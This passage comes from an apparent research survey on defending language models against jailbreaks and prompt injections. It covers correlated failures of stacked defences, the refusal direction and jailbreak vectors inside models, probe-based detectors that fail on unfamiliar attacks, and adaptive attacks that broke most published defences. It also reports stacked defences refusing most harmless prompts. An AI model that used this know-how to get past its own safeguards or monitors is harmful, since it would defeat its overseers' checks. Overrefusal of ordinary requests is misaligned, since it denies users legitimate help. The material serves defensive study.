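where ρ is the correlation between the failures. This is an exact identity for two yes-or-no outcomes on the same prompts. When the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the two rates simply multiply.

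If p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.3, independent failures give a joint failure rate of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate is

0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.15.

The pair then lets through about 15% of the attacks, two and a half times as many as if the defences failed independently. This is still better than the stronger defence alone, which lets through 20%. The weaker defence would add nothing only if it failed on every attack that got past the stronger one. With these two failure rates, that happens at a correlation of about 0.76, the highest value possible.

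People who recommend several layers of defence often assume that different mechanisms will make independent mistakes. To test this, researchers have to decide what counts as failing together, and Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the tendency of the same forbidden requests to get past both defences when the attacker writes a new prompt for each defence.
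- Prompt-level co-failure is the tendency of both defences to fail on the same prompt. The correlation in the formula measures this.
- The assembled-stack residual is the success rate of an attacker who targets all the defences working together.

The bookshop might use a perplexity filter and a guard model. A customer gets the murderer's name past the filter with a fluent catalogue card, and past the guard model with a string of nonsense. Each defence has failed on the same request, so co-vulnerability is high. If the guard model would have blocked the card and the filter would have blocked the nonsense, neither prompt gets past both defences, and prompt-level co-failure is zero. The customer might still find a third prompt that gets past both.

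### A baseline for correlated failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each defence separately and checked whether the same requests succeeded against different defences. The average correlation was 0.585 across the 15 pairs of defences that exclude the guard model, which could mean that these defences share weaknesses.

To see how much correlation arises without any defence, the researchers ran the genetic search three times against the undefended model, changing only the random seed. The correlations between the runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Some requests are easier than others, and any two runs will tend to succeed on the easy ones.

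The correlations between pairs of defences look unremarkable against this baseline. The highest, 0.646 between the two probes, was only 0.026 above the average for repeated runs, which themselves differed by up to 0.094. When the researchers adjusted for how easily each request succeeded without a defence, the average correlation between defences fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The results for the attacker model support the same conclusion. Its baseline was lower, at 0.296, and no pair exceeded it by more than 0.030.

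The experiment gives no basis for attributing the correlation to similarity between the defences. It also doesn't establish that the defences fail independently, since independent failures would have a correlation near zero, not near 0.6. Pairs that include the guard model had correlations of at most 0.11, mainly because the guard model blocked almost everything, which left few failures to compare.

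In a test of all seven defences on the same 800 prompts, the perplexity-type filter and the early-layer probe blocked nothing, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. Both were also perfectly correlated with having no defence at all. Because neither did anything on these prompts, the correlation between them doesn't show whether their mechanisms are alike. Four of the seven defences left nearly every reply unchanged.

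Combining defences may still be useful. Co-vulnerability is calculated from different prompts for each defence, so it can't be put into the formula for a deployed pair. Even on shared prompts, a positive correlation reduces the benefit of adding a defence but doesn't remove it if that defence blocks something the others allow. In this experiment, most defences blocked nothing that the others allowed, at least on Vicuna and with thresholds chosen to block few harmless prompts.

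### What the combinations achieved

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked several combinations directly with the genetic search. They compared each result with the success rate of the attack against the best single defence, and with a prediction made by counting the requests that had beaten every defence separately. On Vicuna, the results were:

| Combination | Best single defence | Predicted | Measured |
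|---|---|---|---|
| All seven defences | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six defences, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Perplexity-type filter and unusual-token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and safety prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Unusual-token statistic and smoothing | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six defences together improved on the best single defence, from 65% to 57%, but the predicted figure was 47%. Developers who test each defence separately and then calculate the combined effect would therefore have overestimated the benefit. With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to show whether the other six defences added anything.

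Combining all seven defences made the model much less useful to ordinary users. The full combination refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while Vicuna alone refused 8. When the defences were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused under at least one of them. The combination also refused 23 prompts that no single defence had caused the model to refuse. The safety prompt and smoothing both change how the model produces its reply, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the full combination refused 398.

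On Llama 2, the full combination stopped all 300 attacks but also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Llama 2 already refused half of the first 100 of those prompts without any added defence.

Yin and colleagues provide a more encouraging example. Their system has two parts. One converts the prompt into a structured summary, reconstructs the prompt from the summary and looks for missing or changed information. The other judges the meaning of the original prompt directly. They tested each part alone and both together on ready-made attack prompts:

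| Defence | PAIR | Requests hidden in code or ciphers | DAN templates | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 34.2% | 0.4% | 42.3% | 1.6% |
| Meaning only | 4.9% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 1.3% |
| Both | 4.9% | 0.1% | 24.9% | 1.9% |

Reconstruction added nothing against PAIR but stopped almost all attacks that hide a request in code or ciphers. Combining defences helped mainly because they covered different kinds of attack. The system refused few harmless requests.

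The improvement against DAN templates is harder to explain. These templates succeeded 42.8% of the time without any defence, so reconstruction alone stopped almost none of them. If the combined system blocks every prompt that either part would block, adding reconstruction should have lowered the success rate from 32.6% to about 32% at best. The reported rate of 24.9% must be partly due to variation between runs or to a different way of combining the two verdicts.

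Yin and colleagues also ran three attacks that searched for prompts that would get past the combined system. PAIR succeeded on 10% of 100 requests, about twice the rate of the ready-made PAIR prompts, and AutoDAN succeeded on 22%.

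## Whether different attacks work the same way inside the model

If every jailbreak stopped a model from refusing by making the same internal change, a defence that detected or reversed that change would also work on attacks nobody has written yet. CAST, which shifts activations in one fixed direction, relies on a similar assumption, but it fails against cipher prompts, which suggests that the assumption doesn't hold for all attacks.

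The bookshop's chatbot could fail in at least two ways. It might not detect that a question on a catalogue card asks for the ending of *The Blue Teapot*, or it might detect this and answer anyway. The customer gets the murderer's name in both cases, but a probe for questions about endings would catch only the second failure.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, provided the best-known evidence for a shared route. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

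r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

They calculated r at every layer and at several token positions, and kept the version that best controlled refusal on separate requests. They call this version the refusal direction.

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference, r, is (3, 0). Adding r to the activations of a typical harmless request gives (4, 1), the harmful average. Removing the direction of r sets the first activation to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

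When Arditi and colleagues added the direction r, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. When they removed r, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Llama 2 7B was a partial exception. With r removed, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests when its standard safety instructions were left out of the prompt, but to only 22.6% when they were included. This suggests that a model can also refuse without using r.

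To see how a jailbreak affects the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on harmful requests alone, with an optimised suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The plain requests and the random suffixes produced activations that pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the optimised suffix, the activations resembled those of harmless requests, and the parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. They acknowledge that this test covered only one suffix on one small model.

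*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports a similar loss of attention on four models for GCG, AutoDAN and attacks that fill the prompt with many examples. The experiment hid part of each finished jailbreak, then restored it in stages. Restoring text gives a model more to attend to, which could explain some of the loss. The random suffixes in the Qwen experiment controlled for this effect.

Researchers still find refusal directions in newer models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 2026). There is less support for the claim that each model has only one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found up to five perpendicular directions in every model it tested, and adding them together in any positive amounts gave a direction that also controlled refusal. An attack could therefore suppress refusal along one of these directions while a defence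 monitors another.

### Similar shifts across jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared jailbreaks with one another directly. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated a jailbreak vector:

v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it),

taken over many harmful requests. They collected 25 types and concentrated on those that worked well on four open models. They then took jailbreaks that had already succeeded, subtracted one type's vector from the activations, and ran the model again. The table gives the average share that still succeeded, across all the types they tested:

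| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Role-play as an amoral adviser | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Request for an encyclopaedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Request hidden among unrelated tasks | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Random vector | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

The GCG vector, which came from nonsense strings, stopped every hand-written template in the test. The random vector also stopped many attacks, sometimes because it garbled the answer, but the jailbreak vectors stopped far more.

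The evidence that different attacks work the same way inside the model doesn't cover two standard encodings that rewrite the whole request, because the collection left them out. CAST's failure with ciphers suggests that such attacks may work differently.

Stopping several attacks by subtracting the same vector also doesn't show that they share a cause. If the subtraction simply pushes the model towards refusing, it will stop attacks that work in quite different ways, along with many harmless requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found this kind of effect in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which compared 11 types of refusal, some concerning safety and others concerning unclear questions or tasks the model could not perform. Each type had its own direction, but adding any of these directions to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93%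 of the harmless ones.

The two teams even interpret similar scores differently. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ball and colleagues found values mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for their jailbreak vectors and treated this as considerable similarity. Joad and colleagues found typical values in the same range for their refusal directions but called many of the directions substantially dissimilar. Both descriptions are defensible, because a score of 0.5 is well above the near-zero score normally expected for unrelated vectors with thousands of entries, but it still corresponds to a 60-degree angle.

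Removing directions revealed differences that adding them had not shown. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for one type of refusal, models answered between 0% and 74% of the prompts they had previously refused, depending on the type and the model. Removing a direction built from all 11 types raised this to between 70% and 87%. They conclude that refusals share a core of internal features and that each type adds some of its own. Jailbreaks may have a similar structure, but the experiment compared types of refusal, not types of attack.

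### Hiding the harm or answering despite it

One proposed shared mechanism is that jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless to the model. Ball and colleagues found that most effective jailbreaks did weaken the model's internal signal for harmful requests, although the effect was much smaller in MPT 7B. But jailbreaks that weakened the signal more were not consistently more successful. For example, one role-play template succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen 14B but appeared to weaken the signal only slightly.

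*Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different points in the prompt. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A defence that measures the harmfulness direction could catch these attacks even though the model complies.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, looked for both patterns in seven attacks on five models. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless rewrites, then applied them to successful jailbreaks. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless. In the last ten layers of Llama 2 7B, they gave the same result for three methods that wrap the request in nested stories, forms or code, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful. GCG prompts fell in between, and the model's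 most likely next tokens included words of both agreement and refusal.

The agreement in the early layers is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the probes only became reliable at around the tenth layer. The differences in later layers are more informative, but they have another possible explanation. He and colleagues trained the probes on plain requests, so a probe might classify a code-completion task as harmless because its format is unfamiliar.

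*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested whether successful attacks turn off safety-related features, and found almost no correlation between success and turning those features off (−0.13). Success was more closely correlated with how much an attack changed the paths that information took through the model (0.46). The reported statistics imply that the study used only about 30 pairs of prompts, each made up of an ordinary prompt and an attack. In at least one pair, the two prompts asked about different subjects, so some of the change in paths may reflect the change of subject.

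*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) looks for a separate explanation of each jailbreak instead of a general one. The method compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. It copies small parts of the plain request's activations into the jailbreak's, one at a time, until the first word of the model's response matches the first word of the original refusal. On a Llama model this took about six changes, while older methods often failed after 20.

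In one AutoDAN example, strengthening a feature associated with harmful requests and weakening one associated with harmless programming questions were enough to undo the attack. The attack had apparently hidden the harm and made the request look like ordinary technical work. Defenders can't easily use this method, though, because it needs the plain request for comparison and they normally receive only the jailbreak.

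### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

A more direct test is to train a probe on some attacks and see whether it detects others. The result matters in practice because *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) already combines a probe with a guard model in a defence designed for deployment.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models. They trained probes to predict from the activations at the end of each prompt whether the attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could detect more complicated patterns. On new prompts from attack methods seen in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate on Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and over 80% accurate on two Llama models and Ministral 8B, compared with 50% for random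 guessing.

They then took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically under 70%, and it often fell below chance. Nonlinear probes had the same problem. The exception was Ministral 8B, where probes did consistently better on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features, although they accept that universal features might exist in a form their probes can't detect.

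The below-chance results could also arise if the probes merely recognise which method produced a prompt. Suppose one method succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, with equal numbers of prompts from each. A probe that predicts success for every prompt from the first method and failure for every prompt from the second will be right 80% of the time. If a third method produces prompts that resemble the first's but succeed only 20% of the time, the same probe will be right only 20% of the time on them. This would happen even if all three methods exploited the same weakness.

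Success rates in the study did differ greatly by method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best 40%. Shifting activations in the directions the probes indicated made harmful answers more or less common, so the probes had picked up something that affects behaviour. But this doesn't rule out the shortcut, since making a prompt look more like one from a successful method could have the same effect.

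*BASIS* (2026) found much better transfer with prompt injections. It trained probes on one of six types of injection against Qwen3-8B and tested them on the other five. Their prediction error (log-loss) was typically between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with 0.69 for giving every prompt a 50% probability. These probes had an easier task, because they only had to detect an attack, not predict whether it would succeed. The six types were also fairly similar, and one of them was a combined attack. A defender can therefore hope to detect variants of a known attack, but the result is weaker evidence that probes would detect attacks of a different kind.

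### Overlap between attacks in activation space

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Kirch and colleagues. They gathered 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations each one produced in a middle layer of Mistral 7B. They plotted these activations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Prompts from different attack families overlapped substantially, even when their wording had little in common.

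If many attacks are redundant in this sense, a developer with a small training budget should avoid paying for near-duplicates. Kang and colleagues tested this by choosing prompts that were far apart in activation space. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen prompts together with ordinary instructions, then counted how many of about 2,000 attack prompts it refused outright in each of two test sets. They compared the results with training on randomly chosen attacks:

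| Attacks used in training | WildJailbreak, spread out | WildJailbreak, random | Skill-Composed, spread out | Skill-Composed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Spreading out the training examples helped modestly. With 100 examples, the model refused about 25% of the WildJailbreak prompts when the examples were spread out, compared with 23% when they weren't. A gap that small could easily be chance in a single comparison, but the spread-out selection did better in all 12 comparisons that Kang and colleagues report. That makes a real effect more likely, though the comparisons reuse the same test prompts. Doubling the number of examples from 50 to 100 made far more difference than how they were chosen.

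Kang and colleagues compared their selection only with random choice, so the experiment also doesn't establish that activations are a better guide for choosing training examples than existing categories of attack. That would require a comparison with examples spread evenly across those categories.

### Why the two results can both be true

Two attacks can overlap on a two-dimensional plot and still differ greatly in other dimensions. If one attack produces activations of (1, 2, 0) and another produces (1, 2, 5), they land on the same point in a plot of the first two numbers. In the Mistral experiment, even 25 dimensions captured only 73% of the variation, so two must have captured less. A probe that reads every activation can use differences that don't appear in the plot.

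Differences in the subject of the requests may also have made the attack families harder to tell apart. Kang and colleagues plotted the activations for whole prompts, which depend on both the wrapper and the payload. Ball and colleagues subtracted the activations for the plain request before making a similar plot, and their jailbreaks clustered clearly by type. Even the GCG prompts clustered, although each request had its own nonsense string.

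More fundamentally, Kang and colleagues asked whether prompts from different families produce similar activations, while Kirch and colleagues asked whether the same features separate successes from failures in each family. Two families could produce similar activations even if different features determine which of their prompts succeed.

The choice of model may matter too. Kirch and colleagues found that probes transferred best on Ministral 8B, a Mistral model with little safety training, and Kang and colleagues looked for overlap only in another such model. Attacks may work more similarly when a model has few safeguards to get around. But the median attack also succeeded 26% of the time on Ministral 8B, compared with 2% to 10% on the other four models. Its probes could therefore be trained on successes from more methods, which might explain their better transfer without any difference in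 how the attacks work. Running both experiments on the same models, before and after safety training, would help to separate these explanations.

### What models share with each other

Different models may share weaknesses even if each attack exploits a different one. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations. They rated the models as more similar when more of these neighbours overlapped.

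The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similar models often come from the same developer and may have had similar safety training, so this correlation alone doesn't show that shared representations cause transfer.

Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. The result also fits the finding that GCG strings transfer well from Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, to GPT-3.5.

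Angell and colleagues conclude from this that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw than the failure of safety training to generalise. The experiment doesn't clearly separate the two explanations, because safety training may leave similar gaps in models that represent prompts in similar ways.

The finding also concerns one attack on several models, so it does not show whether different attacks work the same way inside one model. A role-play template and a GCG string could exploit unrelated weaknesses and still both transfer to a second model if it has the same two weaknesses.

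## How defences perform on attacks they were not built for

Researchers can measure how well a defence works against unfamiliar attacks without knowing how those attacks work inside the model. The result depends largely on what makes the attacks unfamiliar. They may be newer than the ones the developers prepared for, or come from a source the developers never used. The hardest attacks to stop usually come from someone who has studied the defence and keeps trying until something works.

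### Templates from later months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, trained a small language model to tell them apart using the first month's data, and tested it on the other nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

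Over the whole period, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks and a detector retrained every week missed 0.3%, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. The retrained detector needed no human labels after the first month, because each week it classified the new prompts and then trained on its own classifications. Retraining on correct human labels gave the same miss rate.

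A detector can train itself in this way only if attacks change gradually. Suppose the bookshop's detector already catches the librarian's catalogue card. It will probably catch a similar trick that uses a library loan slip, and after training on loan slips it may catch one that uses a museum label. But if the next attack is a string of nonsense tokens, the detector may label it harmless and then train on that wrong label.

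The method also needs enough human labels at the start. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels and retrained the detector monthly, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.5% for one that was never updated. Both figures are for a false-alarm rate of 0.3% on harmless prompts. With human labels at every update, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks.

These data change slowly partly because of how the researchers built them. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks use just 76 wrappers from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on templates. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten wrappers at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and added a different forbidden request to each. A popular wrapper could therefore keep reappearing for months after the detector first trained on it.

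People wrote nearly all of these jailbreaks, so the results reflect slow drift among templates. Piet and colleagues left out optimisation-based attacks because they considered them rarer, more expensive and harder to carry out. That was reasonable for 2023, but coding agents have since made automated attacks cheap. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

### Testing what a wrapper does

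For attacks that look completely new, Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, which ignores how a prompt is worded and tests its effect. It has three steps:

1. Select prompts that have drawn an answer that a moderation tool considers harmful.
2. Use a language model to separate the wrapper from the payload.
3. Put ten other forbidden requests into the wrapper, each concerning a different kind of harm, and send the results to a small test model.

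If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the wrapper as a jailbreak. Counting kinds of harm keeps the system from mistaking one repeated answer for several successes. Suppose the bookshop replaces the question about *The Blue Teapot* with questions about other customers' orders, staff pay and next month's discounts. If the chatbot answers them, the catalogue card works as a general jailbreak. But if it ignores them and names the murderer ten times, the shop still doesn't know whether the card works with other requests.

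Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had obtained harmful answers, while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. (The paper's introduction mistakenly calls this miss rate a detection rate.) The retrained classifier missed 0.2% of jailbreaks in the same collection at the same false alarm rate.

The order reversed for attacks that were new to both systems. Active monitoring detected 79% of successful GCG prompts, compared with 14% for the classifier. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51% and 10%. AutoDAN's prompts are fluent, so the classifier had trouble with readable text as well as nonsense. The test used only 24 GCG strings and 32 AutoDAN texts, each combined with 50 requests, but the differences are large.

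Active monitoring works only after the model has answered, so it can alert the operator to a new attack but can't prevent the first success. It also depends on finding a reusable wrapper, which an attack that rewrites each request from scratch may not have. Most of the optimised attacks it missed got through because the language model failed to separate the wrapper from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

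### Prompts from a source the detector has never seen

A detector can miss even attacks from the same period as its training data if they come from a different dataset. Fomin (2026) gathered 18 public datasets for *When Benchmarks Lie*, containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, along with ordinary emails and questions. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations these prompts produced in four models.

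Researchers usually divide such a collection at random, so prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test data. Fomin also used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUROC was much lower:

| Model | Every dataset in training | Test dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
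| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The chance that the Llama probe scored a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The failures were also hard to predict. In one dataset of prompt injections, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the smaller Qwen probe detected none.

One possible explanation is that probes learn dataset shortcuts, which are features that reveal where a prompt came from but not whether it is an attack. Suppose the bookshop collects its attacks from a web forum and its harmless questions from customer emails, which all end with a signature. A detector could get a perfect score by flagging every prompt without a signature, but it would also flag every harmless question typed into the chat window.

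Fomin's collection makes such shortcuts easy to learn, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, using the Llama model's activations. In a version of the probe that used more interpretable features, 14 of the 50 most influential features lost over half their weight or reversed their effect when Fomin left out a particular dataset.

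However, removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop. Seven standard remedies also had little effect, changing average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Those directions seem to carry some of the information that distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts, so deleting them removes that information too.

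### What counts as unseen

Leaving out a dataset is different from leaving out a kind of attack. If a developer holds out one collection of role-play prompts but trains on another, the detector has still learned about role-play. Fomin compared the two tests on the Llama model:

| Prompts tested | Accuracy with their dataset left out | Accuracy with their whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
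| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections hidden in other text | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The two datasets of plain harmful requests closely resemble each other, so training on one helps with the other. Accuracy on jailbreaks barely changed when Fomin left the jailbreak category out of the training data, but this may be weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Several datasets that mix jailbreaks with other prompts appear to have stayed in the training data.

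The source of a harmful request can affect detection more than its category. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in one and 42.8% in the other. Testing on only one of them would give a developer a very misleading idea of how well the probe detects such requests.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) illustrates how narrow categories can make a test too easy. It held out one type of jailbreak at a time and reports near-perfect detection for three types. All three involve claiming special privileges, and the paper attributes the good results partly to similar types that remained in the training data. The probes discussed earlier, which often did worse than chance at predicting whether held-out attacks would succeed, were tested on attack methods that differed much more.

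### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Even a held-out dataset is fixed before the test begins, whereas a real attacker can change a prompt after each failure. To find out how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing the method they thought most likely to succeed against each one. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, genetic search with a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. All four methods follow the search loop described earlier.

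| How the defence works | Defences tested | Result of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success above 95% against each |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success of 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Success above 90% against three and 71% against PIGuard |
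| Relies on a test hidden from the attacker | MELON, Data Sentinel | Success of 95% against MELON; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task with Data Sentinel |

The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. On a standard set of ready-made attacks, MetaSecAlign allowed 2% to succeed and the first two prompt-based defences as few as 1%. MELON was the only defence that the researchers attacked both with and without knowledge of how it worked. Their search succeeded 95% of the time with that knowledge and 76% without it, so keeping the defence secret offered little protection.

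People did even better than the programs. In a selected set of scenarios, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants between them succeeded in every case. The comparison favours people because it pools hundreds of contestants, any one of whom might find a working prompt, but it shows that a defence can survive a strong automated search and still fail against people. Gradient-based attacks succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, though Nasr and colleagues generally recommend other methods because of the unreliability described earlier.

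Nasr and colleagues say that existing ideas were enough once they adapted them to each defence and put more resources into the search, so the results don't show that the successful attacks were new in kind. The same kinds of attack worked against the defences that add instructions as worked with no defence.

The conditions also favoured the attackers. When the search attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which many real services would not reveal. Nasr and colleagues did not limit their computing budget, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. Most of their tests concerned prompt injection. RPO and Circuit Breakers were the main defences against jailbreaks, and both failed almost completely.

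*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found a similar weakness with less extreme attacks. X-Teaming, an attack that adapts to the model's replies, succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended AI agent. Two fixed defences, one of them Llama Guard 3, reduced the success rate only to 39.9% and 35.2%.

### Stale test suites

Attack success rates can stay low in published tests because the tests are old. According to *Jailbreak Foundry*, new attacks usually reach the standard test collections weeks or months after publication, because engineers have to read each paper and rebuild the attack by hand. In the meantime, a developer can train a model on the attacks already in the collection and get an excellent score. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with other attacks.

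*Jailbreak Foundry* shortens the delay by giving the work to AI agents, which rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates typically differed from the published figures by 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above. Differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so the average difference was only +0.26 points.

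Faster rebuilding would let developers test against last month's attacks instead of last year's, but those attacks still wouldn't be adapted to the defence being tested. To adapt them, a developer has to run a new search against each defence and repeat it whenever the defence changes.

### Retraining from a few examples

If developers can't stop every attack in advance, they may be able to limit the damage by reacting quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a single example of a successful attack is enough to block others like it. They used six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and prompts filled with examples of a model complying.

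For each strategy, the researchers gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it write up to 1,000 imitations for other forbidden requests. They then trained a guard model on the imitations and harmless prompts. They tested the guard model on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on altered versions that were not in its training data. For example, the original cipher attacks used a Caesar cipher or numerical codes for letters, and the altered version used Morse code.

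The retrained guard model stopped 99.6% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded using the original strategies, and 93.6% of those using the altered versions. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Over both groups together, the success rate was 12% when the researchers trained the guard model only on the observed examples, repeated many times, and about 1.3% when they added the full set of imitations.

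This is good evidence that a defender who has seen a strategy once can block close variants of it. The test did not include strategies that were absent from the examples. Peng and colleagues also wrote the altered versions before testing the defence, so nobody was searching for ways around the retrained guard model. They acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might exploit its quirks.

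Rapid retraining also requires somebody to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a reliable check can identify harmful answers after the model has given them. Automated judges often make mistakes, as earlier sections described, but active monitoring could help by finding suspicious wrappers for people to examine. The bookshop can tolerate one spoiled ending while it updates its chatbot, but retraining could come too late if the first successful attack produced real help with a weapon.

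*What Victims Take Away* (2026) provides some evidence from players who attacked one another's systems with prompt injections and could revise their own defences after a breach. Attacks from the family that had caused the breach succeeded against the breached player 52% of the time before a revision and 22% afterwards. Against other players, the same families' success rate hardly changed, from 25% to 26%. When players did not revise their defences, later attacks from the family that had breached them succeeded 55% of the time.

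The comparison with other players makes it unlikely that the attacks simply became weaker. The revisions seem to have removed a particular weakness, but they only brought the breached players' defences to roughly the same level as everyone else's.

More recent systems try to update themselves as they run. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) first looks for prompts unlike those it trained on, and then learns from them. A danger with repeated updates is that the guard model forgets older attacks or starts blocking harmless users. After its updates, *AdaptiveGuard* had an F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts, compared with 80% for a version of Llama Guard. (An F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

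In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), AI agents consult and add to collections of known attack prompts, harmful material and model responses. The paper reports an F1 score of 95.8% and tested more than ten attack strategies, but a high score on a chosen set of attacks doesn't show how well the system would perform against someone trying to manipulate its updates.

### Detectors built without jailbreak examples

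Another defence against unknown attacks is to learn what harmless prompts look like and flag prompts that don't fit the pattern. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* takes this approach with MTK, the detector mentioned in the first section. At every layer of the model, MTK compares each prompt's activations with those of its harmless and malicious reference prompts.

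At each layer, MTK finds the k nearest harmless reference prompts. It then counts how many malicious ones are nearer than the first harmless one, how many are nearer than the second, and so on. If m_j is the count for the j-th harmless prompt, that prompt's overall position is j + m_j, and the average position is

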